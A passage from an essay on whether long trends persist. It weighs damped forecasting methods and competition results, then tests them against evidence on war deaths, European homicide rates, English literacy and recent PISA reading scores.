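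This model conflicts with the Lindy rule because it gives a trend the same chance of surviving whatever its age. Under the Lindy rule, a 100-year trend has a 91 per cent chance of lasting another ten years. In this model, with φ at 0.9 a year, that trend and one that began last year both have a 35 per cent chance. The gap may be smaller in practice, since fitting the model to a long and steady series would give a φ closer to 1. With φ at 0.99 a year, the chance of lasting ten years is 90 per cent.

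### What the forecasting competitions found

The M-competitions, named after their organiser Spyros Makridakis, test forecasting methods on data that the organisers have held back. In the first, which Fildes, Hibon and colleagues reported in 1982, seven experts used 24 methods on up to 1,001 series. Gardner and McKenzie later ran their method on the same series. About 60 per cent were monthly and 18 per cent yearly, and more than half recorded the sales of companies or industries. These were the errors, as a percentage of the true value:

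| Periods ahead | Mean error, damped | Mean error, straight line | Median error, damped | Median error, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 18 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 11.9 | 13.0 |

Damping helped more at longer horizons. It reduced the mean error more than the median error, so much of its value came from avoiding very large misses. But even the longest horizons were fairly short. The yearly forecasts stopped at six years, and only the monthly forecasts ran to 12 or 18 periods, or a year to a year and a half.

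In a sample of 111 series, Gardner and McKenzie found that damping the trend in yearly data gave about the same average error as a straight line. Most of the yearly series had a strong trend, and the fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of them. Damping reduced the error on the quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were much more erratic. For anyone interested in long trends, the yearly result is probably the most important in the paper, although it rests on only 20 series.

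In the third competition, which had 3,003 series, the past data favoured damping more often. In their 2009 paper, Gardner and McKenzie estimated the starting trend from the first five observations of each series, and the fitting procedure selected some damping for 84 per cent of all the series and 71 per cent of the yearly ones. When they estimated it from the whole series, the shares fell to 70 and 57 per cent. A good fit to the past doesn't prove that damping improved the forecasts.

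A method called Theta beat the damped trend in that competition. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) reports that this was the only study in which another method had done so. Theta is also cautious, since it projects half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data. In the sales example, half the slope gives 150 after ten months, close to the damped trend's 159. After thirty months, half the slope gives 250, while the damped trend gives 186. Competitions with short horizons are good evidence for cutting the trend, but they can't show whether it should keep shrinking towards zero.

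The fourth competition had 100,000 series, including 23,000 yearly ones, again with a six-year horizon. In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) list damping first of five principles drawn from this contest and earlier research. The organisers had removed the names of the variables, so competitors couldn't use knowledge of what was driving a series. Damping is therefore a good default for people who, like users of the Lindy rule, know little beyond the numbers.

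But damping every trend is a mistake. In the first competition, Rudolf Lewandowski entered a system that did this. It had some of the lowest median errors but also a few enormous errors, because its forecasts fell far below series with strong trends. The solar and fertility projections that flattened too early made much the same mistake.

Collopy and Armstrong (1992), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, tried to specify when to damp a trend. Their 99 rules for yearly economic and population series were based partly on recordings of five experts making forecasts. The rules damp a trend more if the series is noisy, if its recent direction differs from its long-run direction, or if known causes push against the trend. On 90 series, the rules' median error six years ahead was 42 per cent lower than that of a simple average of forecasts from standard methods. Gardner (1999), in *Rule-based Forecasting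 vs. Damped-trend Exponential Smoothing*, got comparable results from the damped trend alone, so most of the 99 rules may be unnecessary.

### Applying this to a century-long trend

Predicting regression to the mean requires a group of comparable cases. A poor country that grows at 8 per cent is an outlier among well over a hundred others, and their average growth rate is a reasonable guide to its later growth. A trend at the frontier, such as the best performance that any technology has achieved, often has no such comparison group.

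Pritchett and Summers discuss Denmark, a country at the economic frontier, where income per head grew by 1.9 per cent a year between 1890 and 1916. Extending that rate for 94 years gives a forecast for 2010 that is only about 1 per cent too low. They point out that this doesn't contradict their view, because Denmark was already growing at close to the world average, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave the same forecast. They also admit that the example is partly circular, since a country counts as a leader partly because its growth lasted. Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890, but it isn't counted as a leader because its growth didn't last.

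The finding could still apply to a century-long trend that has recently sped up, with the trend's own long-run rate as the mean. Suppose a quantity now at 100 has grown by 1 per cent a year for a century but by 3 per cent a year lately. Thirty more years at 3 per cent would take it to 243. If the extra two points shrink by a tenth each year (φ = 0.9), it reaches 160. If the whole growth rate shrinks towards zero at the same pace, it reaches only 129. The two lower forecasts differ mostly because growth returns to a different rate in each, and the competitions provide no evidence on which rate to use over thirty years.

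Forecasters disagree about whether to use the long-run rate. Gardner (2015) discusses a rule from Scott Armstrong and two colleagues that damps a short-term trend towards the long-term one. Gardner knows of no evidence for it and warns that it can fail at a turning point, because a lasting change looks like a brief departure at first. When a product's sales stop growing, for example, damping towards the earlier growth makes the forecast too high.

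The shortest yearly series in the fourth competition had 13 observations, and competitors forecast the next six, which is proportionally like using a century of data to forecast the next 46 years. The competition results may not carry over to forecasts that long, because trends can behave differently at different scales. A firm's sales can flatten within months because a rival cuts its prices, while literacy or life expectancy changes only as fast as one generation replaces another.

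A direct test would start with many century-long yearly series, chosen without regard to how they ended. It would cut each one off at several dates and compare damped and straight-line forecasts over the next 20 to 50 years. Even a large collection would contain less evidence than it seemed to. If the first 50 years of a 150-year series are used to estimate the trend, the rest has room for only two 50-year forecasts that don't overlap. A world war would also disturb dozens of series at once.

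## The view that many long trends were never established, tested on violence

Forecasters who extend a trend and those who damp it both assume that the trend exists. Sceptics about the data question that assumption. A run of good decades can come from a stationary process, one whose underlying probabilities stay the same over time, even if its results are uneven. The end of such a run is not a reversal, because the underlying probabilities had not improved.

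Suppose a river has a 5 per cent chance of flooding its town each year. About one such town in eight will go forty years without a flood, and the residents may well credit their new drains. A flood in the forty-first year doesn't mean that the risk has risen, since it was 5 per cent all along. (A random walk with drift is different, because every shock moves its level for good.)

Violence is a useful test because the figures for war and homicide behave differently. One war can kill more people than dozens of others combined, whereas a single murder hardly changes a large country's homicide rate. This makes it much easier to mistake luck for a trend with war than with homicide.

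### Pinker's claim about war

In his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that war, homicide and other kinds of violence had declined over history. Much of his argument about war concerns the "Long Peace" after 1945, when death rates in warfare were unusually low.

The claim is about rates, not numbers of deaths. Pinker's *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature* gives two reasons for using rates. First, a larger population contains more potential murderers and despots, so if the number of victims stays the same while the population grows, something important must have changed. Second, people who wonder which era was safer want to know their chance of becoming a victim.

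Dividing war deaths by world population has a large effect, because the population grew from about 1.26 billion in 1850 to 6.07 billion in 2000. If wars had killed the same number of people per decade throughout, the death rate would still have fallen by 79 per cent. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset objects that dividing by world population implies that a war in Yemen should become bloodier when Canada's population doubles. Pinker's measure is the right one for the risk to a randomly chosen person. But it can fall without any change in how often states fight or how many people they kill, so a forecaster who wants to know whether states have become more peaceful also needs the raw numbers.

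Critics also told Pinker that the world had simply been lucky since 1945. Pinker replied that one could equally say the world had just emerged from "a run of stupendous bad luck" in which Hitler, Stalin and Mao all took over powerful states. This is a fair answer, but it also concedes something to sceptics who doubt there was a trend, because the end of a run of bad luck isn't a trend either.

### Clauset's simulated histories

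*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests the Long Peace against a model that the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s. In that model, new wars begin at random at a constant average rate, and their sizes follow a power law. The paper applies modern methods to the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. On average, a new war began every 1.91 years. The largest, the Second World War, killed 16.6 million people in battle.

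Sizes like these have a heavy tail, which means that extreme cases are rare but not nearly as rare as in familiar quantities like human height. Clauset fits the power law to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. For a war in that group, the chance that it kills more than *x* people is:

(7,061/*x*)^0.53

By this formula, wars above any given size are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that size. The formula has no finite mean, so the average size of past wars never settles on a fixed value, however long the record. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with their present average. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone walking along a line of them would pass long runs of tiny people and might conclude that Americans were shrinking.

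Clauset tests whether the Long Peace could be a run of this kind by counting "large" wars, the deadliest quarter of the list, which each killed at least 26,625 people in battle. The first row of this table is Clauset's total for 1823–1939 minus the wars of 1914–39.

| Wars that began in | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
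| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset then generates artificial histories that keep the 95 real starting dates but give each war a new size, drawn at random from the 95 real sizes with repeats allowed. These histories contain no trend in the size of wars, because every war has the same chance of being large. Even so, 62 per cent of them include a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, which is as peaceful as 1940–2003. About 11 per cent include a cluster as bad as 1914–39.

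The 62 per cent is the chance of finding such a peace somewhere in the record. A believer in the Long Peace could reply that 1945 is an obvious place to look for a change, so the relevant figure is the chance of such a peace in the years after 1945. At the average rate for the whole period, between eight and nine large wars should begin in any given 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer is roughly 15 per cent. That makes luck a less plausible explanation, but 15 per cent is still far above the 5 per cent threshold below which researchers usually reject chance.

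Clauset also estimates how long the peace would have to last to pass that test. If large wars keep starting every 12.8 years, it would take about another century. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. Clauset's original 2018 paper gave a range of 100 to 140 years, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2018). It takes so long because large wars are rare. Five started in 1940–2003, compared with the 8.5 expected from the long-run average. If the same pattern continued until 2103, there would be about 13 instead of the expected 22, and chance would seldom produce a gap that large.

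This is strong evidence that the peace isn't yet an established trend, but weak evidence that nothing changed. Large wars began half as often after 1940 as before, and with so few cases the test can't distinguish a real halving from luck. Clauset acknowledges the small sample and accepts that there is substantial evidence that forces such as trade and alliances reduce war. He concludes only that any change "cannot have been a dramatic shift". He also suggests that peace in Europe may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, in which case the steady world total would hide opposite regional trends.

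The first row of the table is stronger evidence than the simulations against the view that the world became more peaceful after 1945. It shows that large wars were almost as rare in the 91 years before 1914 as they have been since 1940. Most of the apparent improvement comes from comparing the post-war years with the two world wars and the years between them.

### The search for a change point

Researchers in Oslo studied the size of the same 95 wars, rather than the timing of large ones, and concluded that it had changed. In a first analysis on a University of Oslo blog, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort reports that the median war that began before 1945 killed about 11,800 people in battle, while the median war that began later killed about 5,300.

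Hjort then searched for a change point, the date that best divides the wars into two groups that differ in battle deaths. The method tries each possible date, fits a separate power law to the wars on either side and measures how much better two laws fit the data than one. For the 51 wars above Clauset's threshold, the best date was 7 February 1965, when the main phase of the Vietnam War began. The fitted laws imply that about 11 per cent of such wars before that date, and about 1 per cent after it, would kill more than a million people in battle. But these wars also became more frequent, going from one every 3.8 years before the date to one every 2.7 years after it.

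Hjort gives a probability of 0.007 that chance alone would produce so large a difference in size. That figure overstates the evidence because it treats 1965 as a date chosen in advance, but Hjort picked it because it showed the greatest contrast. Formal tests for breaks of unknown date correct for this kind of search. Hjort's general check for a change at any date didn't rule out chance, and a version tuned to detect this sort of break gave a probability of 0.06.

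The full study, *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020), moved the most likely date of the break to 1950. In the university's research magazine, Apollon, Håvard Mokleiv Nygård says that wars since the Korean War have killed a quarter as many people as wars before it. Hjort says the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but thinks the difference is clear whatever the date. Céline Cunen goes further, saying, "We can already now say that the world has become a more peaceful place".

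Fagan and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, also find a break around 1950, along with another around 1910 and possible ones in the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s. If the process behind battle deaths changed that often, it wasn't stationary, but a forecaster would have little reason to expect the latest phase to last.

The estimated chance of a very large war depends heavily on whether the model uses one power law or two. Clauset's stationary model gives a 43 per cent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a century, while Hjort's fit for the years since 1965 implies about 3 per cent. The lower figure rests on 14 wars, all far less deadly than the Second World War. If the tail were heavier by one standard error, an ordinary amount of statistical uncertainty, the chance would be about 17 per cent.

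Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, reject the Long Peace outright. They argue that naive methods produced it, that small changes in how researchers arrange the data can undo it, and that reports of past death tolls are unreliable. Pinker found the attack odd, and points out in *Fooled by Belligerence* that his book's chapter on major war opens with 21 pages on how historians read too much into trends, followed by a dozen on the heavy tail.

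In his 2019 book *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also doubted that war had become less deadly. Williams's *Is War Less Deadly?* repeats the book's analysis with simpler methods. To measure how often states go to war, Braumoeller preferred to count wars per pair of states that could realistically fight each other, because counting every possible pair would create a false decline as the number of countries grew. Fifty countries form 1,225 pairs and 200 countries form 19,900, so the rate of war per pair would fall by 94 per cent even if the number of wars stayed the same.

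Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count different things. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, studied wars within states as well as between them and found no evidence that their raw sizes had declined. Hjort divided battle deaths by world population and found a statistically significant downward trend. Adding civil wars gives researchers more cases but mixes two kinds of conflict. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) finds that civil wars tend to kill fewer people than wars between states, though they can last far longer.

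### What the fighting of 2025 can show

The world had 65 armed conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one government, the most since records began in 1946. The records include any such conflict that kills at least 25 people in a year. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states*, eight of the 65 were between states, up from two in 2023, and organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Rustad (2026), in the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Conflict trends*, uses Uppsala's data but gives a total of more than 255,000, so the two summaries differ by about 4 per cent even for a year as recent as 2025.

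The figures count against the Long Peace but do not refute it. About 154,000 of the deaths came from fighting between organised forces in which at least one side was a state, or roughly 2 per 100,000 people worldwide. The Second World War killed about 120 per 100,000 in battle in an average year, so a return to violence on that scale would require a roughly sixtyfold increase.

Adding 2025 would hardly change the results of Clauset's model. The war in Ukraine counts as large on its 2025 deaths alone, but the chance of at least one large war beginning between 2004 and 2025 is about 95 per cent at the average rate since 1823 and 82 per cent at the calmer rate since 1940. At least one such war is therefore almost equally likely whether or not the world became more peaceful. The Oslo team's claim concerns the sizes of many wars, so one more war can't settle that claim either.

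The number of conflicts between states has risen sharply, but a two-year rise is much too short to count as a reversal. The evidence for a reversal is better in civil wars. Their number peaked around 1992, fell, and began to climb again around 2011, according to Apollon. Pinker already accepted in a 2015 lecture that the decline of violence had reversed in this one area (Harvard Gazette, 2015). There were 57 conflicts within states in 2025, which suggests that the rise has lasted well over ten years. However, the decline before it lasted only about twenty years, which is too short to count as a century-long trend.

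### The homicide series

Homicide is a much stronger case of reversal. Eisner collected national homicide rates for seventeen European countries, with some records starting in 1840 or earlier, and averaged the rates for the nine countries with the most complete records.

| Decade | Homicides per 100,000 people | Spread between countries (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1880s | 2.31 | 1.58 |
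| 1900s | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| 1930s | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| 1950s | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 1960s | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 1970s | 1.02 | 0.27 |
| 1980s | 1.33 | 0.34 |
| 1990s | 1.43 | 0.40 |
| 2000–04 | 1.29 | 0.45 |

A stationary process can't plausibly explain these figures. England and Wales had about 280 killings a year when the rate was at its lowest, around 1961. If killings were independent of one another, chance would typically move that number by about 17, or 6 per cent, but the rate nearly tripled by 2003. The timing was also similar across countries, with the low falling between 1953 and 1968 in all fourteen for which Eisner calculated turning points.

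The size of the rise depends on the measure. Eisner's figures for individual countries give an average increase of 179 per cent, but they compare each country's lowest five years with its highest five, so some of that increase is noise. The nine-country average rose by 86 per cent between the 1960s and the 1990s. By either measure, the rise was large and lasting, and it easily passes the ten-year test.

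The average makes the earlier decline look smoother than it was. In Germany, homicide rose from 1.5 per 100,000 in the 1880s to 2.4 in the 1910s, and it also rose in Belgium and France in the decades before the First World War. Finland's rate climbed from 3.0 in the 1890s to 12.3 in the 1910s. Eisner leaves Finland out of the average as an outlier, which is reasonable for describing western Europe's common path, but someone forecasting Finland's own rate in 1900 could not have left it out. A count of trend reversals that included only a single entry for "European homicide" would miss these earlier reversals.

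### Doubts about the medieval figures

The homicide decline is famous largely because of older estimates that put the late medieval rate at 30 to 60 per 100,000 people. In *Hard numbers?*, Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues (2021) examined the database behind those figures, which had grown to 823 local estimates by 2014. They found that England, the most important case, has virtually no usable records between about 1350 and 1559. For Amsterdam, the surviving body inspections from 1666 onwards describe the injuries but don't state whether a death was a murder, an accident or a suicide. The historian Pieter Spierenburg had to judge from the wounds. A knife wound in the back suggests murder, but a single bullet wound could fit any of the three. Coroners also took bribes, and nobody knows how many people lived in most medieval towns.

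Eisner concedes that the estimates are not "precise measurements", but he argues that many separate local studies find similar long-run patterns and that systematic distortion can't plausibly explain them all. His argument is convincing for the overall direction of the trend. For there to have been no decline by the 1950s, even the low end of the medieval estimates would have to be nearly forty times too high, a far larger error than getting a town's population wrong by half would cause.

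The critique applies more strongly to claims about the trend's shape. Because the records have gaps of two centuries, nobody can show that the decline was steady or date its start with confidence. Better records also show long rises. Homicide in Sweden and Finland increased from about 1770 to 1840, and the historian Peter King found increases lasting decades in parts of northern England and Scotland around the 1820s to 1840s.

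The start date also changes the Lindy rule's estimate in 1955. If the decline began around 1840, as the national statistics suggest, the rule would have given it an 8 per cent chance of ending within ten years, compared with 2 per cent if it began in the sixteenth century. The critique of medieval sources does not weaken the evidence for the modern reversal, because Sweden has had national mortality statistics since the mid-eighteenth century and most of western Europe had usable figures by the late nineteenth.

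### Why killings rose after 1960

The additional victims after 1960 were mostly men, especially young men, killed in public places. In England and Wales, the homicide risk for men aged 20 to 40 rose five- to sevenfold between the 1950s and the 1990s. Killings of strangers rose from about 50 around 1970 to about 400 around 2000, while killings within families declined moderately. The earlier decline had affected the same group. In Switzerland, the homicide rate among men in their twenties fell by 94 per cent in the eighty years before 1960.

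Eisner attributes both the fall and the later rise in violence to changing ideals of how to live. Between about 1850 and 1950, schools, churches, families and labour unions taught self-control, devotion to family and respectability. Men who had absorbed these ideals were less likely to answer an insult with a knife, and they drank less. In Sweden, alcohol consumption per head halved between the 1860s and the 1930s. Eisner argues that from the late 1950s an ideal of self-expression displaced this restraint, most clearly in youth subcultures such as Britain's teddy boys and mods.

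The rival explanations fit poorly with when or where violence rose. The sociologist Jock Young blamed insecure work and the shrinking of the welfare state. But violence began to rise more than a decade before the oil crisis of 1973, and it rose in Sweden and Denmark, which kept their welfare states and showed no evidence of growing inequality. Violence had also kept falling through the Great Depression. Charles Murray blamed overly generous welfare, but that doesn't explain why homicide followed such similar paths in countries whose welfare systems grew at different speeds.

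Another theory is that crime grows with opportunity, because richer people spend more time and money away from home. But those opportunities also grew during the century of decline. Policing doesn't explain the pattern either, since police forces were larger in the violent decades than in the peaceful ones. An increase in the number of young adults doesn't seem to explain it, because the results barely changed when Eisner adjusted the figures for age in England and Wales and in Switzerland.

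Eisner's theory survives these tests partly because it is hard to test. He admits that there are hardly any quantitative indicators of the cultural shift, and asks whether the theory can be "moved beyond the level of speculation". Researchers can use culture to explain a fall, a rise and another fall equally well if they identify the relevant change in values afterwards. The common timing supports a cause that crosses borders, but culture is not the only such cause.

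### What came before the rise

The clearest sign in the figures was that the rate had stopped falling. It averaged 0.79 in the 1950s and 0.77 in the 1960s, after decades of much larger declines. But a rate that low has little room to fall further, so a forecaster could have expected it to flatten without expecting it to double.

Differences between countries had also narrowed to their smallest on record, but they had been narrowing since the 1880s and couldn't have been used to predict when the trend would turn. The economy showed no obvious sign of trouble either, as prosperity grew in the 1950s. Youth subcultures appeared a few years before the rise, but people had no good reason at the time to treat them as a warning about murder.

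All three simple forecasts of the homicide rate would have been too low if made in 1955. The rate fell by about 1.5 per cent a year from the 1880s to the 1950s, and continuing at that pace would have brought it to about 0.4 by 2002. A fully damped forecast would have stayed at 0.8, and a partly damped one would have fallen between the two. The actual average for 2000–04 was 1.29. Damping would have reduced the error, but it couldn't have predicted a rise.

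Homicide rates then began to fall again, after peaking in 1992 on average across Eisner's countries, the same year as in the United States. Austria's rate fell from 1.49 in 1992 to 0.55 in 2003, and Italy went from more than 1,600 killings in 1991 to about 550 ten years later. Homicide fell in France and Germany although unemployment stayed high, and kept rising in England and Ireland although unemployment dropped. The rise lasted about thirty years in Sweden but more than forty in England and Wales, where the rate was still at its highest when the series ended.

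## Literacy and reading skill

When English literacy stalled around 1750, about four men in ten still couldn't sign their names. It therefore had plenty of room to rise, unlike homicide in the 1950s, which was so rare that it had little room to fall further.

By 1750, literacy in England had been rising for roughly two centuries. *Education and Skills during the First Industrial Revolution in England* (De Pleijt, Koschnick and Wallis, 2026) reports that the number of endowed primary schools, which were funded by charitable gifts, grew from 314 in 1675 to 1,352 in 1750. Literacy stagnated over the next eighty years, and fell in some groups, even though the growth in schools would have suggested that it was about to rise faster.

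### Signatures as a measure of literacy

From 1754, almost every couple who married in England and Wales had to sign the parish register or make a mark in it. Historians treat the share who signed as the literacy rate. Schools taught reading a few years before writing, so more people could read than could sign. Fewer could write with any ease. The rate also lags behind changes in schooling by about 15 years, the typical gap between school and marriage.

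| | Men who could sign | Women who could sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1530s | 14% | 3% |
| About 1800 | 60% | 40% |
| 1841–45 | 67% | 51% |
| 1913 | 99% | 99% |

The first two rows are estimates by the historian David Cressy, which de Pleijt (2016) cites in *Human capital formation in the long run*. The last two come from official returns that David Vincent quotes in *The Modern History of Literacy*.

Men's literacy hovered around 60 per cent from 1750 to 1850, so nationally it stalled without reversing. The estimates for years before 1754 rely on church and secular records other than marriage registers, so the measure changed at about the time the trend stopped. But that change can't explain a stall that lasted for decades within the marriage registers.

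Men's literacy rose by about 0.21 percentage points a year from 1530 to 1750. Extending that trend gives forecasts of 80 per cent for the early 1840s, which is 12 points too high, and 94 per cent for 1913, which is only 5 points too low. Assuming no further rise after 1750 would have given a smaller error for the early 1840s, 7 points, but an error of 39 points for 1913. Literacy later caught up, helped by cheap paper and metal pens, which arrived around the middle of the nineteenth century, and by an 1870 law that opened the way to compulsory schooling.

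### Factories and child labour

The usual explanation for the stall is that machines let early factories replace trained craftsmen with women, children and unskilled men. Children who went to school gave up wages, and the jobs they took later often didn't require reading.

The local evidence mostly fits. *Innocence and Experience* (Henderson, 2024), a thesis on early schooling in England and Wales, reviews it in detail. In Halifax, the one major industrial town in the historian Lawrence Stone's sample, the share of people who signed their names almost halved between 1799 and 1837. The share also fell in Lancashire and several other industrial districts, but rose in several hundred rural parishes. In Hertfordshire, where children plaited straw for hats at home, signature rates were low in the places with the most child labour, so factories weren't the only possible cause.

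The timing is harder to reconcile with factories as the cause. Thomas Laqueur, another historian, dated the factory system from 1774, so the first generation it could have affected married in the 1790s. Literacy in Lancashire had begun to fall forty years earlier and started to recover around 1800, just as the factories spread. Laqueur blamed population growth, which outpaced the supply of schools. Economic historians have since found that industry grew earlier and more gradually than Laqueur assumed, so the early decline does overlap with the growth of wool manufacturing and mining, and the dates are consistent with either industry or population growth as the cause.

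A statistical study of steam engines also complicates the child-labour explanation. It found that counties with more engines in 1800 had about the same overall literacy among people born between 1806 and 1816, but a wider gap between men and women. Henderson points out that factories weren't known for paying boys and girls differently, so wages should have drawn both out of school.

Industry did have some use for education. De Pleijt and colleagues studied parishes that received a new school or teaching fund, often through somebody's will, so the timing of the gift probably didn't depend on local business conditions. The gifts raised the number of apprentices in trades that needed reading, writing or mathematics by about 10 per cent and had no effect on other trades. But these artisans were a small part of the workforce, and their schooling could easily have been worthwhile while average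 literacy stagnated.

### Readers who never learned to write

Signatures are a less reliable measure of reading in the districts where they fell most. Many working children there went to school only on Sundays, and Sunday schools often taught reading but not writing, which was considered unsuitable for the Sabbath. In Salford in the 1830s, only 17 per cent of Sunday schools taught writing. When a royal commission asked factory workers in 1833, 86 per cent said they could read and 43 per cent said they could write. If children in a growing mill town moved from day schools to Sunday schools, signatures would fall even if just as many learned to read.

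School attendance figures also suggest that signatures undercount schooling. De Pleijt's method estimates the number of pupils from signatures by assuming that each person who could sign had two years of primary school. For 1835, it implies that about 412,000 children were in primary school at any one time, excluding those who went on to grammar school. Pupil counts by parish overseers in 1833 put the true figure near 974,000. The two figures could match if each child stayed for 4.7 years, but working-class men who wrote autobiographies had spent an average of only 2.4 years at day school in the 1830s. Henderson concludes that signatures probably miss more than half of primary pupils.

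Henderson (2025), in *The expansion of basic education during ‘deskilling’ technological change*, therefore proposes a different measure, age heaping, which is the tendency of people who don't know their exact age to give a round number. If nobody rounds, about 20 per cent of adults will report an age ending in 0 or 5, so a figure of 30 per cent means that about one adult in eight is rounding. Historians usually treat age heaping as a test of numeracy, but Henderson finds that it is closely related to both reading and writing. By this measure, industrialisation increased basic learning. Henderson argues that this happened because regular attendance at Sunday school showed employers that a child was diligent, so families didn't need the lessons to be useful at work.

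*Rethinking age heaping* finds that education explained little of the variation in age rounding in nineteenth-century Italian censuses. It treats age heaping as a sign of general modernisation, such as more contact with officials who ask for dates of birth, rather than of individual skill. This is a serious concern for Henderson's result, because industrial districts were modernising in this way. But the figures for Sunday schools and factory workers don't depend on age heaping, and they are enough to show that signatures understate reading.

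So the evidence still supports a national stall in signing, and probably local declines in writing in Lancashire and Halifax. Migration may have exaggerated the local declines, since many newcomers to industrial towns had little schooling. It is doubtful that fewer people could read.

The reversal was clearer in secondary schooling. De Pleijt estimates that one boy in seven went to secondary school at the end of the seventeenth century, but only one in thirty by the 1880s. This estimate is based on the number and size of schools, so Henderson's objection to signatures doesn't affect it. Some of the fall may reflect a change in taste, because most of these schools taught Latin, while newer ones offered bookkeeping and navigation instead.

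### Reading scores since 2000

The modern case is about reading skill in populations where nearly everyone can read. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, began in 2000. Average reading scores in OECD countries peaked around 2012 and have fallen since. They fell 28 points between 2015 and 2025, which the OECD equates to about one and a half years of learning. Half of that drop, 14 points, came after 2022, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*.

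Converting points into years of progress is rough because pupils gain about 20 points a year on average, but estimates range from 11 in Serbia to 34 in Scotland. A loss of 28 points would be more than two years of progress in Serbia but less than one in Scotland. The decline itself is easier to establish. The share of pupils below the basic level of reading rose by 10 percentage points in a decade, and scores fell between 2022 and 2025 in 42 of the 74 countries and regions with comparable results.

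The fall in 15-year-olds' reading scores since about 2012 meets the ten-year threshold for a reversal. But it can't count as the end of a century-long trend, because the rise before it lasted only about twelve years and nobody gave comparable tests to that age group in 1925.

Lower scores could reflect changes in the test or in pupils' effort instead of weaker reading. PISA adopted a new reading framework in 2018 and kept it for 2025, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, so the change could affect the comparison with 2015 but not the 14-point drop since 2022. Pupils also reported making less effort, and the OECD looked for signs of this in their answers in *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles*. If tiredness were to blame, the decline should be worse among pupils who took the reading test in the second hour, but in most countries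 it was at least as bad among those who took it in the first. Giving the same answer to every question on a questionnaire with contradictory statements is a common sign of inattention, and fewer pupils did this than in 2018. Average science scores also hardly changed after 2022, which would be odd if pupils had simply stopped trying.

### School closures, screens and a changing intake

COVID-19 school closures don't explain why the decline began, because they started in 2020, about eight years after the peak. They also don't match the differences in how countries' scores changed. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020 and lost 21 points in reading between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica and Colombia closed theirs for around 20 weeks, but Costa Rica's score didn't change significantly and Colombia's fell by 9 points.

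That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because much of the damage from closures should already have shown up in the 2022 results. The pandemic could still have contributed to the later drop. Pupils who took the test in 2025 were 10 or 11 when the pandemic began, an age at which children move from basic reading to harder texts, and many kept missing school afterwards. Among nine- and ten-year-olds in OECD countries, the share absent at least once a fortnight rose from 10.7 per cent in 2019 to 14.8 per cent in 2023. The decline began before the pandemic, which may have made it steeper.

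Screens fit the dates better. Smartphones were spreading when scores peaked, and the pupils of 2025, born around 2009, grew up with them. The pattern of the decline also suggests a link to screens. Success rates fell fastest on tasks with long texts. Between 2018 and 2022, pupils held up best when they only had to find a single piece of information. The share who answered simple reading questions quickly and wrongly rose from almost 7 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2025. Reading for pleasure had already declined between 2009 and 2018.

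None of this proves that screens are the cause, and the OECD doesn't claim that it does. Many other things changed in the same years. For example, teachers spent 16 per cent of class time keeping order in 2024, up from 13 per cent in 2018. Anyone who blames screens also has to explain why the ten-year trend in reading was −64 points in Iceland and −62 in the Netherlands but only −7 in Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom, where teenagers have phones too.

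A third possible explanation is a change in the student body, but the OECD's analysis found that this doesn't explain the overall decline. Schools in many OECD countries did report more refugees and more children who speak another language at home. An influx of disadvantaged pupils would lower the average without making better-off pupils read worse, yet between 2022 and 2025 reading scores fell by 20 points among advantaged pupils and by only 4 among disadvantaged ones.

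Changes in intake matter more in poorer countries, where many teenagers who would once have left school now stay and take the test. To allow for this, the OECD tracks the lowest score among the top quarter of all 15-year-olds, including those not in school. In Costa Rica, average reading scores fell over the decade, but this threshold held steady. The average fell largely because more children were in school.

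### Adults, and the spread of basic literacy

Adults' reading has weakened as well, though less uniformly. The OECD's survey of adult skills tests people aged 16 to 65. Its 2023 round covered 31 countries and economies, 27 of which had taken part before, according to the OECD's *Executive summary*. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* reports that literacy improved in two of those 27 and stayed about the same in 14, which leaves 11 where it declined. Most of these adults had left school long before 2020, so school closures can't be the main reason.

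In most countries the weakest tenth of adults got worse while the top tenth improved, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024). Among 15-year-olds, by contrast, scores fell even for strong readers. Ageing and immigration could explain part of the adult decline, because older and foreign-born people are more likely to have low scores. A poor result at 15 needn't be permanent. In countries such as Norway, England and Ireland, people born in 1992–94 read better at around 30 than their age group had at 15.

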